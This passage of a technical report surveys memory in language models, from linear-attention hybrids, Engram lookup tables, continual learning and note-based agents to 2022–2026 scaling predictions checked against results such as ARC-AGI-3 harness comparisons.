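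Training DeltaNet only on copying cut its accuracy at predicting the next token in passages it had not seen before from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore kept ordinary training and changed only the last fifth of it, repeating some sentences later in the same text and giving more weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. Across four linear-attention designs, accuracy at extracting information from documents rose by 18.5 points, while perplexity on ordinary text worsened by about 2 points.

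On rare word pairs that had last appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, the treated models caught up with a transformer that had received only ordinary training. Transformers also benefit from the treatment, so this comparison favours the linear models. Even with the treatment throughout training, Kimi Delta Attention, the strongest of the four designs, extracted information with 48.9 per cent accuracy, slightly below the untreated transformer's 52.1.

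Ordinary training probably falls short partly because recall tokens made up only 1.7 per cent of the text in this study, so a model gains little from learning to predict them. But the transformer learned to copy when trained on the same text, without special treatment. Architecture therefore affects which abilities a model learns with little training, even when another architecture has the capacity for them. For a few thousand items, most of the remaining difference seems to be in how much training each architecture needs, though the two still differ in kind on lists that can grow without limit.

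### Models that mix both kinds of layer

Developers can combine the two designs, using a few attention layers for recall and more efficient recurrent layers for the rest. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison of eight-billion-parameter models in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs. It also mentions a model with hundreds of billions of parameters that has one full attention layer for every seven linear ones. According to *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026), some newer designs also let recurrent layers fetch a few of the best-matching keys and values that the attention layers have stored.

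*Olmo Hybrid* provides the most detailed comparison. It compares Olmo 3, a transformer with seven billion parameters, with a version in which Gated DeltaNet layers replace three-quarters of the attention layers. The replaced layers could look back only 4,096 tokens, so the original model did not use full attention throughout. The two models had nearly the same number of parameters and similar training data and settings.

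In small-scale tests, the transformer and the hybrid recalled single bits from a list almost perfectly. A pure Gated DeltaNet model got 83 per cent right with 64 bits and 68 per cent with 128, where guessing would give 50. On state-based recall, which combines recall with tracking swaps, only the hybrid remained almost perfect at every length tested. Removing the recurrent layers' ability to reverse signs reduced the hybrid's accuracy to 57 per cent at the longest length. The theory predicts both results.

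On ordinary text, the advantage was much smaller. The hybrid reached the transformer's loss with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. It needed 49 per cent fewer to match the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects. On a test of finding information in texts of 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when both used the same method to extend their context windows. At 4,000 tokens the hybrid scored slightly lower, at 92.8 against 95.8. A different extension method raised its score at 64,000 tokens to 85.0, so part of the headline gain of 14.1 points comes from that method rather than the mixed layers.

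The researchers also fitted scaling laws to models with 60 million to about one billion parameters. The hybrid and the transformer had exponents too similar to tell apart, whereas those of the LSTM and the transformer differed. When the researchers assumed equal exponents, the hybrid's coefficient for data was about 12 per cent lower. With an exponent of 0.22, the hybrid needs roughly 1.8 times fewer tokens to reduce the data-dependent part of the loss to the same level. But its projected advantage at $10^{22}$ FLOP is only 0.042 in loss, and the margin of error includes zero. The same change of architecture therefore makes a qualitative difference on one artificial task, but on general text, as far as anyone can tell, it reduces the data needed by a constant factor of less than two.

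### Adding a lookup table

Developers have also tried to improve a transformer's other associative memory, the one in its parameters. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of designs that includes the memory layers Berges and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025. These designs put a large store of learned keys and values inside the network. Each token uses only a few entries, so developers can enlarge the store with hardly any extra arithmetic.

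Cheng and colleagues, at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, built a simpler memory called Engram. It ignores differences such as capital letters and uses a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers in several large tables. The model fetches the vectors in those rows and compares them with its current representation of the text. It adds them to that representation if they fit, and a gate reduces them almost to zero if they don't. The gate is useful because a phrase can have several meanings and different phrases can map to the same row.

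Engram finds an entry from the content of the text, but only when the wording matches. Hopfield's ideal memory would find Wannier's article from the misspelling "Vannier", whereas Engram would look in unrelated rows. Engram can still reduce the work left to the rest of the network. In one example, an ordinary model needed about six layers to combine the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of the right person. A table can supply a representation of a common phrase like this in one step.

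The Engram model and the ordinary mixture-of-experts model it was compared with both had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. To make room for 5.7 billion parameters of memory, the Engram model had 55 selectable experts instead of 72.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
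| MMLU (academic subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Surprisingly, the gain was larger in reasoning than in factual recall. Cheng and colleagues think that the table frees the early layers for other work. In support, they found that the representations in the Engram model's fifth layer were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the other model. They compared only one model of each kind, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

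The Engram model matched the other model's final loss after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, a modest reduction of about 8 per cent. But average loss did not reflect most of the difference in recall. When the two models had equal loss and the same extra training on long texts, the Engram model was better at finding several items in a text of about 32,000 tokens, with 97.0 per cent accuracy against 84.2.

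The model did best when about a fifth to a quarter of the spare parameters (those that a token doesn't use) went to the table and the rest went to experts. Shifting much more to the table made the model worse, so memory could not replace computation. In a smaller model, adding memory without removing experts kept lowering the loss, up to about 13 billion extra parameters. The table is an architectural change that created a new kind of capacity for developers to scale. In a test, keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics chip slowed the model by less than 3 per cent.

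When the researchers switched the table off after training, the model kept only 29 per cent of its score on TriviaQA but 93 per cent on a reading test where the answer was in the text. The model evidently relied on the table for facts and on attention for what it was reading. Switching the table off exaggerates its importance somewhat, because the model had never trained without it.

DeepSeek has since used the design in a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion Engram parameters in two modules, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a similar memory in a Qwen model. In all these systems, training fills the tables, so the tables can hold more facts but don't record anything new while the model is in use.

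## Learning from few examples and keeping what is learned

Engram's tables took 262 billion tokens of training to fill, and they stopped changing when training ended. A child learns to talk from far less language, and adults keep learning new facts and skills. When people say that large models lack something that human memory has, they often mean one of these two abilities.

### A child's ration of words

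A child who heard 20,000 words a day would hear 100 million in a little under 14 years. Current language models are typically trained on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026). At the child's rate, hearing one trillion words would take about 137,000 years.

Some of this gap exists because the model also learns contract law, organic chemistry and many languages, not because it learns less efficiently. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, allows a fairer comparison. Entrants train a model on fewer than 10 million words in one track and fewer than 100 million in another. One of the tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new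 track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

The rules let a model read the text ten times and set no limit on compute, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains. Entrants can therefore add parameters and arithmetic but not text, and the Chinchilla formula suggests that this would help little. The formula's data term, the extra loss from having limited text, is 2.36 for 100 million tokens and 0.09 for ten trillion, whatever the model's size. An extra loss of 2.36 means the model typically gives the right token about a tenth of the probability it would give with unlimited text. The formula was fitted to models that read much more text, so it may overstate the loss here, but it shows why entrants look for better methods and not just bigger models.

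In 2025, AMLM hard decay ranked first on language tasks in the smaller track. It learns by filling in hidden words, and the method for choosing which words to hide changes during training. Other strong entries combined filling in words with predicting the next one. These entries were distinguished by their training task, not by a new way of storing memories. Filling in hidden words also reduced the reversal curse, so this kind of training may simply get more out of each sentence.

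The competition's text only roughly resembles the language a child encounters. In the first round, just 39 per cent of it was plausible input for a child, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

### What evolution and the senses supply

Defenders of large models reply that a newborn's brain has already been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so it is fairer to compare a model's training with evolution and childhood together.

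Evolution can pass on only a limited amount of information, though. The human genome has about three billion letters with four possible values each, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the whole body. A trillion words of text take up about 6,000 gigabytes. Genes therefore can't contain anything like the content of a model's training data, but they can contain a good plan for which cells connect to which, how connections change with experience, and what a baby pays attention to. Such a plan is a form of organisation, so anyone who explains children's efficiency by evolution has conceded a good deal to the moderate structure view. An advocate of capacity can answer that evolution found the plan through an enormous search, and that training may find an equally good one inside a large network's parameters.

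The less data a learner has, the more its design matters. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that a model trained on a child-sized amount of text mostly reflects its built-in bias, which comes from its architecture, training algorithm and starting parameters. A BabyLM model that learns grammar well therefore doesn't show that children learn it the same way, because the model's designers may have chosen a bias that suits the tests but has no counterpart in the brain.

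The argument that children also learn from other senses fits the capacity view better, since sights and sounds are also data. A child who hears "dog" often sees one too. But children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight is unlikely to explain most of the gap in grammar between children and text-only models. It could still help a great deal with learning what words refer to. BabyLM has included a track for models that also learn from input other than text, and another in which a small model interacts with a larger one.

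Large models need many examples to learn something in their parameters, but attention lets them use a new name after seeing it once.

### Why new learning overwrites old

The obvious way to make a model learn during use is to keep training it on whatever it encounters. Researchers call this finetuning when it starts from a finished model. This causes trouble because the same parameters store both the new material and the old.

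Suppose a model has two parameters, both equal to 1. Each question is a pair of numbers, and the model multiplies each number by the matching parameter and adds the results. For the old question, (1, 1), it outputs 2, which is correct. For a new question, (1, 0), it outputs 1, but the correct answer is 3. Training on the new question alone raises the first parameter to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The model now outputs the correct answer to the new question but 4 for the old one. Parameters of 3 and −1 would have given the correct answer to both, so the model had enough capacity. It lost the old answer because the new question's second number is 0, so training on it could not lower the second parameter.

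If training alternates between the two questions, the parameters approach 3 and −1. This method, called replay, works, but a model that learns for years would have to keep retraining on more and more old material.

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured how much a real model forgets. They taught a model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 facts from a trivia quiz, one after another, then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. After ordinary finetuning, its score fell by 89 per cent. With LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains small tables added beside them, the score still fell by 71 per cent.

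Their own method lost 11 per cent while learning at least as many of the new facts. They replaced one feed-forward part of the model with a memory layer, a large store of learned keys and values. For each new fact, they updated only 500 of the million slots, choosing those that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. The model forgot more when they updated every slot the fact touched, because some slots help with grammar or general topics, and changing those damages everything that relies on them.

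The comparison has some weaknesses. The memory layer had more capacity, with about a billion numbers compared with 50 million in the part it replaced. The researchers also trained it with a different algorithm, although it still forgot less when they used the same one for all three methods. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to already trained models and found a similar pattern. Ordinary finetuning learned little and badly damaged the model's performance on math word problems, while sparse updates caused little forgetting.

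Sparse updates reduce forgetting but don't make learning from one example easier. For each fact, Lin and colleagues filled a batch of 64 training examples with paraphrases of the same statement, whereas a person can often remember such a fact after hearing it once.

### A lower loss is not a memory

An update can also make a fact more probable without making the model able to recall it. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on made-up access codes. They gave each model a single LoRA update on a sentence containing the code, removed the sentence, and asked for the code later. The update made the correct code clearly more probable in all three models, but none of them produced it in any of 48 attempts.

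With a stronger update, the smallest model recalled the code 73 per cent of the time, and 54 per cent of the time when the researchers reworded the question. But on questions unrelated to the codes, the update reduced the share of tests in which the model's behaviour stayed intact from 97.9 to 9.7 per cent.

Written notes did much better in the easy version of this test, where a keyword search could fetch the original sentence. The smallest model answered all 48 questions correctly. Notes also worked for corrections. When the researchers replaced an old code with a new one, the model with an updated note gave only the new code in 68 of 72 cases and both codes in the other four. After a single LoRA update, the model gave neither code in all 72 cases.

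To make the search harder, the researchers added misleading notes that paraphrased the right one. The search again failed every time, ranking the right note first in none of 48 cases. A system can therefore store every note perfectly and still fail to recall the right one by its content.

The experiment shows that researchers need to test recall directly, because a fall in loss is not enough to establish it. Learning in the parameters could still work, since these models are small and a single update is a crude method.

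### The zero in the AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests from human psychology to measure ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

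Long-term memory storage, one of the ten, covers linking unrelated items (4 points), remembering the gist of stories and events (3) and recalling something exactly (3). The sample questions include "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" and a request for the user's grocery list. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on all three parts.

The total more than doubled between the two models while this score stayed at zero, as expected on the structure view. However, scores for speed and for retrieving stored knowledge didn't improve either. The zero also follows almost directly from how developers run the models. If the parameters are frozen and each conversation starts with an empty context window, a model of any size has nowhere to keep yesterday's conversation. For a model on its own, this is a difference in kind, but developers can remove it by letting the model save a file. The scores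 date from 2025, so they don't cover the memory features of later systems.

Averaging can hide such a gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term storage would still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore also reports the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, so one score near zero pulls down the whole result. GPT-5's working memory, for example, scores 43.8 out of 100 by the ordinary average but 1.9 by the geometric mean, because its score for sounds was zero.

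### Titans

*Titans* (2025), from researchers at Google, describes a family of models whose memory is a small neural network. The memory's weights change as the model processes text. Attention covers only a limited window of recent text, and the memory has to preserve information from earlier text.

For each token, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The memory $M$ predicts the value from the key, and its error is $\ell=\lVert M(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$. The weights then change by

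$$S_t=\eta_tS_{t-1}-\theta_t\nabla\ell,\qquad M_t=(1-\alpha_t)M_{t-1}+S_t.$$

Subtracting the gradient $\nabla\ell$, which the researchers call "surprise", reduces the error. If the memory already predicts the value, the gradient is close to zero and the token barely changes the memory. The first term of $S_t$ carries over part of the previous change. Without this term, the memory might record the first words of an important event and miss the rest, because later words are less surprising. The factor $1-\alpha_t$ makes old content fade. The model computes $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ from the input, and learns how to do so during ordinary training.

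DeltaNet also corrects what its table returns for the current key. Titans replaces the table with a network that can have several layers and adds the carried-over surprise. *Decision Titan* (2026) describes three ways to connect the memory to attention. The memory's output can serve as extra context or control how much of attention's output gets through, or the memory can be a separate layer before attention.

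Other researchers have had trouble confirming the results. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original publication came without code and left several design choices unclear.

Titans changes its weights during use, but *ATLAS* (2025), which presents a successor, acknowledges that what is learned typically does not persist once the memory is cleared. In this report's terms, the changing weights are therefore run-time memory, like a recurrent model's hidden state, and Titans is not a continual learner.

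### Nested Learning

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, try to connect fast and slow memory. Citing Scoville and Milner, they compare current language models to people who can't form new lasting memories, because nothing passes from a transformer's context window into its parameters.

Their remedy is a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different rates. A block with period $C$ changes its weights once every $C$ tokens, using the sum of the corrections computed from those tokens. One block might update every 500 tokens, another every 5,000 and another every 50,000. If new material overwrites something in a fast block, a slower block may still hold it. The reasoning is the same as in the theory of complementary learning systems, but with a range of speeds instead of two.

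Their full model, Hope, puts a modified version of Titans in front of these blocks. This version also adapts how it computes its keys, values and learning rates while it reads. The researchers trained Hope from scratch at two sizes, 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The larger model had a perplexity of 14.39 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.92 for a transformer, a difference in loss of about 0.22. It averaged 58.0 on a set of common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for the transformer.

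The results for recall were different. The next table shows accuracy at finding planted items in texts of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. Hope-Attention is a variant that combines ordinary attention with the multi-speed blocks.

| Model | One pass-key, 16,000 tokens | Item among several keys, 4,000 tokens | Item among several keys, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 79.8 | 79.4 | 61.4 |
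| Titans | 100 | 26.4 | 8.2 |
| Hope | 100 | 29.4 | 14.8 |
| Hope-Attention | 100 | 80.2 | 60.8 |

Hope found a single pass-key every time, but when the text contained several keys, it did far worse than the transformer. Its fixed-size memory has the same weakness as the memory in earlier recurrent models. Putting attention back restored recall, so the multi-speed blocks are better seen as an addition to attention than a replacement for it.

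To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with three and eight billion parameters, converted their feed-forward parts into multi-speed blocks, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. In one test, the models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. A model that relied only on its context window did reasonably well when it learned each language separately, but fell back almost to its original level when it learned them one after the other. With three additional levels of memory, Hope kept nearly all its ability.

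This is encouraging evidence for the structure view, because the designs read the same material but store it differently. But Hope's inventors ran the comparisons themselves, the models were small by current standards, and the tests measured retention across two language lessons, not across months of unrelated work.

### Successors in 2026

More recent designs are meant to avoid training a new kind of model from scratch. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) uses some of a transformer's existing feed-forward weights as the changing memory and updates them after each chunk of text. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) changes the memory's prediction target to the model's own internal representation of the next position, which should make the updates more useful for predicting text. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds an external memory to an already trained model and uses it in place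 of long-range attention, mainly to reduce the computation needed to process long texts.

All three count as progress on long texts, but Song and colleagues found that this kind of evidence falls short of supporting claims about lasting memory. Most of the 24 papers they examined on related methods, all available by April 2026, showed that a model adapted to a recent stretch of text or to a task with a clear score. This does not show that a model can learn a user's preference from one remark and apply it a week later.

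### The case for notes

A simpler proposal does not change the architecture. The model works in a long context window, writes down what it may need later, and searches its files when a new task begins. In *The AI Hippocampus*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2026) compare such searchable stores to the hippocampus because both can record something new without slow retraining of the main network.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts stored experience as learning only if it stays usable, improves later behaviour and doesn't damage abilities that are still useful. Suppose a programming agent discovers that a test fails unless it restarts the database first, and writes this down. It has learned something if it finds the note next month and restarts the database before running the test. It can also learn what to write down by noticing which notes proved useful. Neither kind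 of learning requires changing the model's parameters.

Notes are also more practical because people can read, correct and delete them, whereas a fact stored in the parameters is hard to find and even harder to remove.

Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and retrieval "capability contortions", strengths that developers use to compensate for a weakness. They argue that very long contexts take too much compute, can overload attention, and won't scale to tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. The compute required is a real problem. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour fills a window of 256,000 in about five hours, and making the window ten times longer requires about a hundred times as many comparisons between tokens. But an agent that keeps good notes doesn't need its whole history in the window, just as an engineer on a two-year project doesn't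 reread every email. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that retrieval can't replace an integrated memory, but they don't measure how much an agent with notes could do.

A stronger objection is that some learning is hard to write down. Reading a violinist's notes on bowing would not make someone a violinist, and a model with frozen parameters can use a note only if it already has the skills to apply it. The translation experiment shows that this limit is less strict than it sounds, since a model could begin to translate an unfamiliar language using only material in its context. But adding a second language removed most of the gain, which shows the weakness of relying on context.

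As a middle course, developers can collect an agent's notes and periodically train the next version of the model on them, mixing in old data to prevent forgetting. This would use today's architecture to move knowledge from a fast store, the notes, to a slow one, the model's weights, roughly as the hippocampus is thought to help move memories into the cortex. Doing this separately for every user would be expensive, and each round of training could still damage older abilities.

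### What would show that a new memory is needed

A useful experiment would give the same months of work to three systems with equal starting ability and equal compute. The first keeps its parameters frozen and relies on a long context, notes and search. The second is an ordinary transformer that researchers regularly retrain on its own experience mixed with old data. The third has a new memory mechanism such as Hope's.

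| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The system with notes keeps pace with the others | Neither changing parameters nor a new architecture is necessary |
| Notes fall behind, but regular retraining keeps pace | Parameters have to change, but the existing architecture is enough |
| Only the new mechanism keeps improving | The work requires a kind of memory that current designs lack |

The third result would support the strong structure view only if it held at several scales. If the other two systems caught up when given larger models, bigger stores or more compute, the new mechanism would save resources but would not be necessary.

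The experiment should include a skill that is hard to put into words, such as playing a newly invented game against strong opponents, because testing only memory for names and preferences would favour notes. The researchers would also have to check for the failures that Song and colleagues found: facts that a model can't recall when the wording changes, corrections that don't replace the old version, and new learning that damages unrelated abilities.

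## Predictions about the limits of scaling, checked against results

Nobody has yet run that experiment. But people on both sides have publicly predicted what scaling would and would not achieve, and results up to December 2026 show how some of those predictions turned out. A warning that a trend "might" end can never be proved wrong, so predictions with a date or a number are the most useful.

### The wall of 2022

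In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the article "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He repeats its two central paragraphs in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). In the first, he argues that the measures that had improved with scale, such as success at predicting words, do not capture "genuine comprehension". In the second, he calls scaling laws "mere observations that might not hold forever" and compares them to Moore's law.

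The title was wrong. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one capabilities index, found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The two paragraphs have held up better, although they predict less. They are right that loss leaves out a great deal, and nobody can refute their claim that a scaling law might not hold forever.

Marcus's opponents mostly answered with jokes. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, wrote that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". A few people made stronger claims. In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025.

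Musk's prediction did not come true by the date he gave. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in spring 2026 two of the best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1 per cent on puzzle games that ordinary people can solve. De Freitas gave no date, and his list of remaining work also included making models safer and more efficient, so even he didn't expect size alone to be enough.

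### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". But according to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

In February 2025, Marcus declared that "pure scaling has not worked". His main example was Grok 3, from Musk's company xAI. Musk said that it had used 15 times the compute of Grok 2, yet its answers to Marcus included an earthquake in Montana that never happened, and it couldn't label the parts of a bicycle. These errors count against the expectation that 15 times the compute would produce a reliable system, but not against scaling laws, which predict a much smaller gain. With the exponent of one sixth that Liu and Gore propose, 15 times the compute removes only about 36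 per cent of the reducible loss, so many errors should remain.

Marcus also predicted that test-time compute, as he calls the inference compute of reasoning systems, would help for a while, mainly in mathematics and programming. In those fields, developers can generate huge numbers of problems with answers that a computer can verify. He thought test-time compute was "unlikely to work well" in the open-ended real world.

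The forecast was too pessimistic about how far the method would spread but right that errors would remain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. In one test, which is neither mathematics nor programming in the usual sense, a model must find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports and work out an answer, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, which means it went wrong at least once on more than a third of them.

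### Altman's bet and the survey of researchers

Marcus thinks Altman has since come to agree with him. *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes Altman as saying in a 2026 talk, "I bet there is another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs.

The headline goes further than the quoted passage, in which Altman says he expects a better design to exist, not that AGI is impossible without one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the change from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of several hundred at 2023 budgets. Another saving of that size would be worth a great deal of money even to a company whose present design could reach the same goal at greater expense. A supporter of the moderate structure view would make the same prediction as Altman. Because he set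 no deadline, it can't yet be proved wrong.

Marcus also names LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as people who no longer believe in pure scaling. LeCun may not have changed his mind, because in his 2022 joke he defended deep learning in general and made no claim about scale.

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76 per cent of 475 researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield general intelligence. Nobody can check this forecast yet, and it may never be checkable, because the result depends on what counts as a current approach. Reasoning models were only months old in early 2025. People who count them as current can say that the approach has been scaled up enormously since then and the question is still open, while others can say that developers abandoned the approach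 before anyone could test it. The survey is good evidence that only a minority of specialists were enthusiastic about scaling, but it is not independent evidence about which architectures will work.

### Puzzles designed to resist scale

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has never seen. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after an unstated change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, introduced ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 with the slogan "Scale is not enough".

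At first the results supported this. ARC Prize holds an annual contest on puzzles that it keeps private. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its technical report, reports a winning score of 24.03 per cent. The winner, NVARC, used synthetic training puzzles and test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's examples before it answers. Commercial models did somewhat better. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. The company Poetiq reached 54 per cent with a system that repeatedly refined the answers of Gemini 3 Pro, at $30 per puzzle.

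A year later, the test was nearly solved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent. According to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the system ran on open-source AI without internet access, so it could not use the largest commercial models.

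The slogan was therefore right in one sense. The contest score nearly quadrupled in a year, and the gain can't have come simply from renting a bigger model, although the open models that contestants built on had also improved. Very small systems also did surprisingly well. Faisal mentions one with 76 million parameters that scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Opus 4.5's score was close to that, though the two may have been tested on different puzzles.

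Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program that uses no neural networks and searches for short rules that explain a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33 per cent on the published puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. They could look at those puzzles while designing the program, so the score is less impressive than a similar one on hidden puzzles would be. But combining the program with NVARC's neural system produced a score of 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, better than either achieved alone.

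These results show that a small program with the right design can match a much larger one on one kind of puzzle. They show much less about general intelligence, since Case and Danger's program can't hold a conversation.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games with no stated rules or goals. A player has to experiment to learn what the moves do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many moves it takes compared with people. At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent.

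A score of 100 per cent is well above what a typical person achieves. ARC Prize found that people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored about 48 per cent on the public games.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this figure scandalous for a model so good at programming and mathematics. The low score was partly due to the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. In a game, the harness shows the model the screen, passes its move to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can see when it chooses its next move. This limit matters because the context window is the model's only record of the game.

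OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

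OpenAI built a harness that kept the model's reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it sells the interface it recommends, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect in its own tests of the next model.

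### The same model with two memories

That model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games hidden from the public. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own methods for managing context, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before each move.

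| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, extra thinking made a big difference, although, oddly, no reasoning beat low reasoning. With the adapter, extra thinking made almost no difference. Perhaps much of the thinking in the standard harness went into reconstructing what the model had already worked out and lost. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with no reasoning scored 34 points higher than the standard harness with maximum reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the standard harness.

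The gap between the two columns comes mainly from better organisation of the memory the model had while it played. The parameters are the same, and the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved, so the gap doesn't come from model size or extra inference compute. Retained reasoning is partly extra memory, but compaction works by discarding most of the text and keeping a good summary.

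This result supports the structure view, but in a form that many of its defenders would not choose, because OpenAI could improve the memory by switching on a feature of the surrounding software. It shows that memory can be the bottleneck and that developers can sometimes improve it without changing the transformer. The result covers only a few hours of play in one game at a time, so it does not address the failure to remember across weeks, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero.

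The model itself mattered as well. On the standard harness, the score rose from Sol's 7.8 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about two months, which is a very large gain. Many people instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which came from a different harness.

By December, the scores on the standard harness had risen further, as Faisal reports:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
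|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's gap narrowed from about 37 points to 30, and Fable 5.2, using only its own notes, did better than either OpenAI model. Newer models may be learning to write down what they will need, which would make the choice of harness less important.

### A prediction that ARC Prize got wrong

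Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to need many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels. On average, it used about half as many.

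The prediction that learning from little experience would continue to separate people from machines has clearly failed here, though this applies to learning within a game. Astra had already read more text than any person could, and the count does not include its training.

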